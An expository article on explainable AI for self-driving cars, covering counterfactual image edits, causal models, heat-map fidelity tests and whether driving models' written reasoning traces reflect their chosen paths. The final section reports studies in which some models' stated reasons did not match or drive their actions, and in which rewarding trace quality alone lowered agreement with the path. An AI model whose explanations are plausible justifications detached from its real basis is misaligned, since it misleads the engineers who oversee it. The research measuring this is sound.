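The smallest change to a camera image that alters a decision may be noise too slight for a person to see, and such noise does not explain the decision. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) notes that methods which only keep the change small ignore what realistic data look like. Driving researchers therefore often edit recognisable things in the image. *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes a method that removes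 a pedestrian from an intersection. If the command changes from "Stop" to "Go", the pedestrian caused the stop. *SAFE* (2023) uses a heat map to choose what to edit, and in one scene fades out the vehicle ahead until the decision becomes "Go".

Other researchers use generative models, which can produce realistic images of altered scenes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that STEEX changes the style of a scene but keeps its layout, and that its successor, OCTET, can also move objects. *SAFE* criticises both methods because users must select the features to modify, which can leave the altered image further than necessary from the point where the model's decision changes.

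Engineers can edit a scene to test whether a car braked for brake lights instead of a pedestrian. If the car still brakes after they delete the pedestrian, but not after they delete the brake lights, they have good evidence that it was responding to the lights. They still have to check that the editing software did not leave a smudge on the road that affected the decision.

### Observing a condition and setting it

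Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out any model of cause and effect, so their search can change the road from wet to dry without changing the rain. That may be acceptable for describing a decision model, but a safety engineer also wants to know which real-world conditions lead to failures, and correlations can be misleading for that purpose.

Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in rain and 1% in dry weather. Drivers run the wipers 90% of the time in rain and 5% of the time when it is dry, and the wipers have no effect on the detector. An engineer who looks only at recordings with the wipers on finds a miss rate of

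P(miss | wipers on) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.05 × 1%) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 4.3%

The same calculation with the wipers off gives 1.1%. It looks as if switching off the wipers would prevent three quarters of the misses. But if the engineer switches the wipers on in every drive, the weather stays as it was:

P(miss | do(wipers on)) = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

Switching them off in every drive also gives 1.8%. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks a variable that someone has set rather than observed.

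An engineer can make such predictions with a structural causal model, which is a graph of cause-and-effect links with an equation for each variable. In the example, one arrow runs from rain to wipers and another from rain to misses. To predict the effect of setting the wipers, the engineer replaces the wiper equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Experts can draw the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from data by checking which variables remain related once others are taken into account. Either can get the graph wrong. If the wipers did smear the camera's view, a graph without an arrow from wipers to misses would give false predictions.

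Editing an image and rerunning the network changes only the network's input. Removing raindrops from a picture therefore does not show the full effect of dry weather, which would also affect umbrella use, reflections and the speed of traffic.

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) fitted a structural causal model to data from a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and text and produces driving actions. The data cover 1,996 real driving clips, each in one clean and 39 disturbed versions, and include how far the planned path deviated. The disturbances were of seven kinds, at various strengths. In the fitted graph, brightness, darkness and noise affected the path. Fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor did not appear in the graph, even when the team refitted it on ten different splits of the data.

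However, a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. This comparison was already an experiment, because the researchers had applied the disturbances themselves, and the fitted graph missed over half of the effects it showed. Engineers most need a causal model when they cannot run an experiment, for example after a crash on a public road, but then they also have no easy way to notice that the graph is missing an arrow.

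The team applied SHAP to the same data, using a separate model that predicts how far the path deviates. That model accounted for only about 12% of the variation. SHAP's attributions describe this weak predictor, and only indirectly the VLA that drives the car. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features in 53% of the unnoticed failures that the team examined.

### Models that people can follow by design

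Engineers can avoid post-hoc explanations by building an inherently interpretable model. One way to do this with a neural network is to add a concept layer, which estimates human-named concepts such as "head", "legs" and "umbrella". The network then computes its answer from these concepts alone. When it misses a pedestrian, an engineer can check which concept had the wrong value. The part that turns pixels into concepts remains opaque, like the network that drew tissue maps in DeepMind's eye-scan system.

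*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes several designs of this kind. Losch and colleagues built an image-labelling network in which every channel of one layer corresponds to a visual concept. Feifel and colleagues built a pedestrian detector that learns typical examples, which engineers can plot and inspect. Chaghazardi and colleagues classified traffic signs with logical rules about colour and shape, and found their system more robust to adversarial attacks than leading alternatives.

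These explanations add almost no computation at run time, because they are part of the calculation. They take work during development, when someone has to decide which concepts matter and often label them in thousands of images. For planning, designers usually work with named manoeuvres such as "change lane left", and a search or a decision tree selects among them. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that this takes extensive knowledge of driving and may not scale to more complex decisions.

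The structure of a whole driving system can also help explain its decisions. In a modular system, the perception module passes a list of objects to the prediction module, which passes their likely paths to the planning module. After a near miss with a pedestrian, engineers can check these intermediate outputs to find out whether the system failed to detect the pedestrian, expected the pedestrian to stand still, or planned badly despite a correct forecast. An end-to-end system replaces perception and planning with a single network, although engineers often keep control separate. It has no such intermediate outputs unless its designers add them.

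Some end-to-end driving networks output a map of the scene from above, or a forecast of which areas other road users will occupy, along with a planned path. How much these outputs explain the plan depends on how the network uses them. A planner by Sadat and colleagues uses the forecast in ranking possible paths, so the forecast affects which path it chooses. If a network produces a map only as a by-product, the map could be accurate even though the plan depends on something else. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that intermediate outputs may be unreliable and cannot directly explain an end-to-end network's decisions.

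### What driving researchers use

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and selected 84 papers on explainable AI for safe or trustworthy driving. The largest group, about 35 papers, describes ways to extract extra information from a model that remains opaque, mostly as heat maps, intermediate outputs or attention weights. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that control how much it uses each part of its input. They are popular because many networks calculate them anyway, although tests have cast doubt on them as explanations. About 22 papers present inherently interpretable designs. Most of the rest approximate an opaque model with a simpler one or use a simple model to check an opaque one's output.

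In this review, SHAP is described in three papers and Grad-CAM in seven, and attention is more common than either, although Priyadershi and colleagues call SHAP the most frequent method. Causal models are rare in driving research, but they do appear. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* describes a "functional causal model", a method closely related to structural causal models, which Li and colleagues used to find objects whose removal turns "Stop" into "Go". Priyadershi and colleagues write that structural causal models themselves appear neither there nor in this review.

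Most research on perception deals with cameras, although many leading systems also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. End-to-end systems attract a lot of attention, but nearly all the methods for them provide only auxiliary information. The review found no end-to-end system that was interpretable by design.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its users may not know which. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation serves as the explanation.

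Lundberg and Lee argued that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that the most accurate models are often complex and need a simpler approximation to explain them. Rudin disputed the need for complex models, arguing that simple ones often predict about as well when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a patient's measurements.

The main reply to Rudin is that interpretable models sometimes perform worse. In the ventilator study, logistic regression scored clearly below the convolutional network. A better interpretable model might have closed the gap, so this result does not refute Rudin, but it gave Jia and colleagues a reason to choose the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report a smaller drop in performance for images. An earlier heat-map method required developers to rebuild and retrain the network with a simpler final stage, which raised its error rate from 30.4%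 to 33.4%. Grad-CAM avoids this increase because it leaves the network unchanged.

Scale is a harder problem for Rudin's position. Developers can label every concept that matters for traffic signs, but nobody has a complete list of what matters on a city street. An end-to-end network can learn features that no designer thought to name, and its developers can optimise all of them together for driving. Kuznietsov and colleagues give this as a reason for end-to-end designs, but acknowledge that errors are easier to trace in modular ones.

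The 2026 study of a VLA by Priyadershi and colleagues supports both sides. It shows that developers now work with models far larger in scope than a traffic-sign classifier, and that these models have no inherently interpretable replacement yet. But the post-hoc tools performed badly on the VLA. Grad-CAM could not run on its architecture, SHAP relied on a weak predictor, and the causal graph missed four of seven disturbances. The study covered only one model and did not compare it with a modular system on the same roads, so it cannot show which design drives more safely.

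Developers can combine opaque and interpretable components in one car. Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework in which opaque components drive while interpretable ones check their output and can take over if they detect a problem. The framework is only a concept, but parts of it exist. For example, Schmidt and colleagues trained a decision tree to check a motion planner. People can read the tree and engineers can formally verify it, but the evaluation covered only lane changes.

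## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

If Rudin is right that every post-hoc explanation is wrong for some inputs, a certifier needs a way to tell whether a particular explanation is wrong. Researchers have no correct explanation of a neural network's decision to compare it with, so they test fidelity indirectly. They remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as important and check whether the output changes, scramble the model and check whether the explanation changes, or build a model that makes decisions in a known way and check whether the explanation matches.

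### Why a convincing heat map can be false

A heat map that highlights what people would have looked at themselves may not be true to the model, though people tend to trust it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared common heat-map methods with an edge detector, a filter that traces the outlines in an image and uses no trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. In a picture of a man on a crossing, such a filter would trace the man whether or not the car had detected him.

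A correct heat map can also look wrong. If a car brakes because of the brake lights ahead, the correct map highlights those lights and not a pedestrian in the same image. A reviewer might well prefer a false map that highlights the pedestrian.

Some benchmarks score how well the map falls on the labelled object. This measure, called localisation, agrees with fidelity only if the model uses the object. The test can also be too easy. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on most networks when the target was a box around the object. A stricter check against the object's exact outline showed that the box had inflated their scores.

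### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test ranks the pixels by the heat map, replaces the top few with a neutral value such as black, and runs the model again. It repeats this with the next few until a set share of the image is gone. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model uses, the model's score falls sharply early on, so a smaller area under the score curve means higher fidelity. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains.

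A hypothetical detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9. Two heat maps rank the parts of the image differently, and software removes a fifth of the image at each step.

| Share of image removed | Score, following map A | Score, following map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for map A is

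0.2 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.0/2) = 0.25

The same sum for map B gives 0.47, so map A has the higher fidelity on this test.

An object detector outputs boxes as well as scores, so the test must account for position. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) multiplies the detector's confidence by the overlap between the new box and the original one. The study compared two methods of explaining one pedestrian detector, YOLOv8s, on 300 detected pedestrians from each of two video collections filmed from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. D-RISE covers the image with 2,000 random masks and records which visible parts keep the detection strong. EigenCAM computes a map from one layer of the network in a single pass, without targeting a particular class. The average area was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM.

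The area also depends on how strongly the detector initially responded. If every score for the pedestrian in the table were halved, so that the first was 0.45, map A's area would drop to 0.125, although the map would be no better. Florez-Zela found this effect in real data, where the rank correlation between D-RISE's area and the initial strength of the detection was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. On PIE, the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence had an average area of 0.083, against 0.200 for the third with the highest. Taken at face value, these areas would mean that the explanations were best for the pedestrians detected with the least confidence. Dividing by the original confidence, as in a formula for detectors in *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), should remove the effect. But Florez-Zela found that a version of this became unstable when the initial response was weak, and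 used it only as a cross-check.

The study therefore compared pedestrians whose initial detections were about equally strong. D-RISE still had a larger area on PIE than on JAAD, by 0.034 to 0.048 in the three middle bands of strength. The same detector and explanation method had different fidelity on different roads. Florez-Zela recommends checking explanations separately for each operating domain, and warns against reading the gaps as safety margins. The study covers only one detector. The largest share of pixels removed is 0.5 in the text but 0.3 in a table, which makes the absolute areas hard to compare with other work. More fundamentally, the test leaves out every pedestrian the detector missed, because a deletion curve has to start from a detection.

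Researchers have also run these tests on networks that plan a car's path from camera images. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) compared three attribution methods on three end-to-end planners, using 1,000 samples from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. RISE, the random-mask method that D-RISE is based on, did clearly worse than the other two, which search for the important regions step by step.

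### What replaces the missing pixels

Covering a pedestrian with a black square removes the pedestrian but also produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the model's score may fall just because the image is strange. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods in *Back to the Baseline*, using over 2,000 images and ResNet50, an older image classifier. They replaced pixels with black, average values, noise or shuffled patches, among other options. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed with the replacement, so a supplier could pick the replacement that favours its own method.

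They also proved that the problem exists even for linear models, so it doesn't depend on a model being complex. Suppose a score is x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by only 3, so x₁ looks more important. But if the tester adds the same small amount of noise to each input, x₂ changes the score three times as much as x₁.

Insertion rankings were steadier in these experiments, but for the bad reason that 80% of an insertion test's score comes from images far from anything natural. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and for most replacements the model classified even that image with confidence. No replacement that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images natural, so they propose computing a replacement specific to each model.

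An alternative called ROAR retrains the network on images that lack the top-ranked pixels, so that such images are no longer unlike its training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that ROAR showed several attribution methods doing little better than random rankings. The drawback is that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one used in the car.

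A good deletion or insertion score can also mislead. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, an absurdly wrong heat map that can outscore leading methods on existing measures. Developers now optimise explanations directly for the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). A high score from such a method is partly a result of that optimisation, so a certifier would want to see a different test as well.

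### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues left the image alone and damaged the model. Their parameter randomisation test has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights in the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the heat map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until nothing that the network learned is left.
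4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by the correlation between their pixel rankings.

A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially. In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network's heat maps should differ from those of one trained on the real labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the team scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM's maps by combining them with guided backpropagation, did the same. The convincing fine detail in those maps therefore came from a method that hardly depends on what the network has learned.

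Integrated gradients adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one. After the scrambling, the signs of its attributions no longer matched the original, but the bird was still visible in the map, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

This experiment used networks from 2018 or earlier, and its results for individual methods do not hold everywhere. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task, and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. The test is still used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted it to detectors, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ran a variant on 100 images. Failing the test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favor, because a heat map can change with the model and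 still highlight the wrong things.

### Planted causes and small disturbances

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used a modified version of the test with a known right answer. Each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, so a correct heat map of the same image had to highlight a different object for each network. The methods generally produced heat maps that did this.

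Researchers can also check an explanation against a known answer by explaining a transparent model, such as a decision tree, and comparing the explanation with the tree itself. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls this a white box check. For tables of numbers, researchers can generate data from a rule they have written. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on such data and found that none was best in all conditions.

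These tests give clear results, but they use simple problems. A method that can tell a digit from a shape may still fail on a detector in heavy rain. The NVIDIA study of a VLA came closer to real driving, and its fitted causal graph missed most of the disturbances that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

Stability tests change an image too slightly for a person to notice and check whether the explanation stays roughly the same. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that researchers have designed invisible changes that alter a heat map. If a car's decision stays the same while its explanation shifts from the pedestrian to a lamp post, an engineer can learn little from either explanation.

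Nishankar and colleagues measured stability in a 2026 benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. The networks included transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. Grad-CAM and related methods were unstable on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, was consistently stable but located objects poorly. An attribution map that never changed would be perfectly stable but explain nothing, so stability is useful only alongside a test of fidelity.

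The benchmark also found that how explanation methods rank on convolutional networks does not reliably carry over to transformers. A supplier who justifies an explanation method with results from older convolutional networks would need to test it again on the model in the car.

### Different explanations of one decision

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post-hoc methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. Some disagreement is harmless, since the methods compute different things. But an engineer who wants to know whether the car would brake if the pedestrian weren't there needs one answer, which two popular methods may be unable to give.

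Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for SHAP and integrated gradients. They asked whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the output would respond to a change in one feature near the current input. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs.
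- If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the same attribution as it would alone.
- Some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the current input and another way further off, as neural networks are.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than random guessing. In the worst case,

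specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of reporting no effect when none exists. Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for each, which is enough to reach the limit.

Two invented models with a single input, the amount of rain, illustrate why. The first gives a braking score of 0.6 for today's rain and averages 0.4 over the reference inputs, so the attribution of rain has to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The second also gives 0.6 today, but its score drops sharply if the rain gets slightly heavier. Higher scores in very different conditions, such as a cloudburst, keep its average at 0.4. Rain therefore gets an attribution of 0.2 in both models, although only the second would stop braking in slightly heavier rain.

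The theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, while an engineer would ask about a whole pedestrian. The networks were also small and are now old, although the theorem applies equally to newer ones that meet its assumptions. It does not cover Grad-CAM, whose heat maps do not add up in the way the theorem requires.

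Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing a feature's effect directly, by changing the feature and running the model many times. This works if engineers know a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, the output can change no faster than the input, and they test whether a 5% change in the input moves the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of finding an effect in one feature after five runs. Getting above 90% for ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

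### Conflicting measures

The result of a fidelity test depends on what the tester takes an explanation to claim, even if the test is run perfectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three established measures. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when it sees only the features that the explanation names, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better. Infidelity is the average squared difference, over many changes to the input, between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change.

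Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In an invented example, a car approaches a crossing on a wet road behind another car whose brake lights are on, and the first car's model gives a braking score of 0.9. One explanation attributes the score to a pedestrian and the other to the wet road.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
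|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wet road | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The pedestrian scores better on sufficiency, and the wet road scores better on comprehensiveness. Removing the pedestrian barely changes the model's output here because the brake lights also make the model brake.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that each pair of the three measures can conflict in this way. They argue that people must justify their choice of measure by how they will use the explanation, and they apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. A safety engineer could reason similarly. To learn whether the car would brake for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the engineer needs the score with only the pedestrian present, which sufficiency measures. That score is only 0.4 in the example, which is worrying.

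Fidelity measures also conflict in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier tests by Tomsett and colleagues, in which the method that came first on one fidelity measure often came last on another. The paper advises developers to report several measures and how they disagree. Nishankar and colleagues found that one common measure, faithfulness correlation, barely separated the 13 methods.

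Fidelity is only one of the qualities people want from an explanation. Timo Speith wrote in *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022) that there was no consensus on the right evaluation methods, or even on which criteria to evaluate. He proposed three criteria: comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability, which is roughly whether people can use the information to judge the system. By the spring of 2025, Speith had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, according to *Explainability in Focus*, a seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly. His review was still under way, and many of the properties overlap or are synonyms, so the count overstates the disagreement. But the seminar participants also noted that the literature defines fidelity itself in many different ways. Kuwajima and Tanaka recommended explainability as a quality indicator, but their 2017 complaint about quality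 indicators in general applies to it too.

### Using an imperfect explanation

Engineers who debug a model can tolerate explanations that are sometimes wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other methods of debugging, validation and verification. Suppose the heat maps for several missed pedestrians all highlight a lamp post. An engineer can edit the lamp post out of the images and run the detector again. If it now detects the pedestrians, the second run is evidence of a fault to repair, whether or not the heat maps were faithful to the model. If nothing changes, the engineer has lost about an hour on a false lead. The practitioners Fresz and colleagues interviewed had likewise found real faults using tools they did not fully trust.

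The defence does not cover every method. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a heat map that stays the same when the model's weights are random cannot help with debugging either. The defence also does not justify using heat maps to show that a model has no faults. An engineer who sees no sign of a fault in a hundred sensible heat maps has learned little about whether there is one, because the method may have drawn a pedestrian-shaped outline each time regardless of the model's weights.

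*Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a benchmark of models that monitor whether a driver's eyes are open, gives fidelity a similarly limited role. It reports deletion and insertion results for diagnosis but does not include them in its requirements for using a model in a car.

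## Driving models that explain themselves in words

Some recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) for driving output both a driving path and a sentence explaining it, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". Researchers call this sentence a reasoning trace. It comes from the model itself rather than from a separate method such as a heat map. Anyone can read it, but it may be only a justification for the path and not the rationale, which is the information that actually led to the path.

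### From captions to driving paths

In 2018 Kim and colleagues published BDD-X, a small dataset of driving videos with human-written explanations of what the drivers did. Researchers could use it to train models to caption driving videos with reasons for the driver's actions. Later teams used language models to produce such explanations in larger numbers.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from systems that output only text to systems that also output a driving path, the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. The early systems showed that a language model could reason about a traffic scene, but they did not always turn the reasoning into driving. The survey warns that the text and the path may be unconnected. In some designs, both come from the same image features and the path does not depend on the text, so the text may explain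 the action only after the fact.

### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

NVIDIA presented its VLA in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model works in four steps:

1. It takes in camera images from the past two seconds, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction. NVIDIA's main experiments used two forward-facing cameras.
2. An encoder turns each image into 160 tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process in the same way as words.
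3. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason generates the trace word by word, using the images, the motion and the words so far.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, generates the path as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and how sharply the car should curve.

The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten small steps:

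a_(t+0.1) = a_t + 0.1 × v(a_t, o, r)

In this equation, a_t is the unfinished path, o is the images and motion, r is the trace, and v is the correction the network has learned to make. Because v depends on both o and r, the trace can influence the path, but the images can also determine it directly. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same connection, in which the action expert can access everything the language model has stored about the images, the motion and the text. The design therefore allows the trace to be a rationale but does not ensure it.

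Generating the trace takes most of the computing time. On a recent NVIDIA processor, the model took 99 milliseconds in total, including 70 to generate a 40-token trace. A version without a trace took 29 milliseconds.

### Where the reasons come from

To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a "chain of causation", a sentence that links a driving decision to its causes. In earlier datasets, the company had found explanations that gave vague advice to be cautious, cited irrelevant details such as sunny weather, or cited causes that appeared in the video only after the driver had acted.

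To avoid these faults, human annotators first watch the two seconds before the decision and note possible causes. They then watch the next six seconds, choose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions, and write a sentence that uses only the causes they have already noted. NVIDIA wanted people to label or verify about a tenth of the data. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest using a similar procedure. They receive the car's later path to help identify the decision, but are told to take the causes from the first two seconds.

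Neither the annotators nor GPT-5 has access to the driver's reason for braking, so they pick the most plausible visible cause. If the driver was reacting to brake lights but the label mentions a pedestrian, the model learns to mention the pedestrian whenever it brakes in such a scene. The labels are justifications, so a model could imitate them perfectly even if its text never described what its own path depends on.

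NVIDIA then trained a small version of the model further with up to three rewards. The first was a score from 0 to 5, given by a larger reasoning model, for how well each trace matched the label. The second used rules to check whether the manoeuvre in the trace matched the path. The third favoured safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's. The table gives the results; a close encounter is a near miss or worse with another road user.

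| Training | Trace score | Agreement of trace and path | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With trace reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With trace and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning trace, the stated reasons scored higher but matched the driving less often. NVIDIA was testing its own model, but the result is more credible because it is unfavourable to the company. The agreement reward fixed the mismatch only for manoeuvres. Its rules would accept either "slow down for the pedestrian" or "slow down for the car ahead", because both match a braking path.

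Other researchers reward fidelity more directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a driving planner trained on about 100,000 scenarios, with a reward that depends partly on a critic model's estimate of fidelity. The evaluation used Google's Gemini to judge the traces, so its results are only as reliable as Gemini's judgement.

### Models from other developers

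Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested two Alpamayo models and two from other developers in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They work at KAIST, a Korean university, so this is an outside test of NVIDIA's claims.

AutoVLA, by Zhou and colleagues, first generates a reasoning trace with several steps. It then builds the path from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, which it treats like further words in the same sequence. The trace is therefore part of the input when the model chooses each movement. ORION, by Fu and colleagues, answers a series of questions about the scene and passes a list of numbers, but not the words themselves, to a separate planner.

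Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, have the same architecture. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 model they tested was trained only on labels, while 1.5 was also trained with rewards.

### Rewriting the reason

If the path depends on the trace, a different trace should lead to a different path. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing each model's own trace, keeping the images the same, and having the model generate a new path from the edited trace. They deleted the trace, replaced it with meaningless dots of the same length, or had a language model change the decision in it, for example to pass a truck on the other side.

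Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so the team subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. If a false decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the effect would be 0.6 metres. For comparison, the team measured how far blanking the cameras moved the path. ORION's results come from the DriveLM dataset and the others from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV recordings. All values are in metres.

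| Model | Trace deleted | Trace replaced by dots | Different decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Writing a different decision into ORION's trace had no more effect than paraphrasing the trace. Missing text affected AutoVLA more than false text did. Both models seem to need something in the trace's position but make little use of the trace's meaning.

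Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that reacted clearly to all three ways of changing the decision, so its trace does have some influence on the path. The effects were 14% to 19% as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking every camera is an extreme change, though, and an average shift of 0.64 metres could matter a lot next to a cyclist. Yet deleting the trace made almost no difference, probably because a correct trace mostly repeats what the action expert can already get from the images, and only a false one shifts the path.

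### When the words and the path disagree

Manalu and colleagues also took unedited traces that mention a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is about the rate expected by chance.

The test may understate how well Alpamayo's traces match its driving. The traces often describe a nudge, a brief shift to get around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its position in the lane. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up on the right. NVIDIA's own agreement score of 0.83 is much higher, but it comes from a different, smaller model that the company had trained with rewards for passing the check behind that score.

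AutoVLA's result shows why agreement between the words and the path is weak evidence that the words explain why the model chose that path. On DriveLM, the two agree in more than nine scenes out of ten, but replacing the written decision with a different one moved the path by only 0.196 metres. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left, without either influencing the other. The trace would then describe the manoeuvre correctly but give the wrong cause for it.

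### Changing the scene

Editing the camera images tests whether the trace depends on them. Manalu and colleagues took the object named as the reason in a trace, such as a stopped truck, and removed it from the images with software that also erases shadows and reflections. They checked the edited images by hand and discarded those with visible leftovers, such as the glow of a tail light. The test covered 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models.

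The new traces no longer mentioned the removed objects, so the text does depend on the scene, but the path did not always change when the text did. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's trace first gave a stopped truck on the left as the reason to nudge right. After the truck was removed, the trace gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason to nudge left, but the path stayed about the same. The truck can hardly have been the reason for that path. The example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but Manalu and colleagues do not report how often it did.

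In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, disturbed the whole image. They tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips, adding four levels of noise and two of fog, and making the images darker or brighter. They then compared the 15,968 disturbed runs with clean ones. The trace changed in 5,443 of the disturbed runs, about a third. In those runs the path deviated by 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres when the trace stayed the same.

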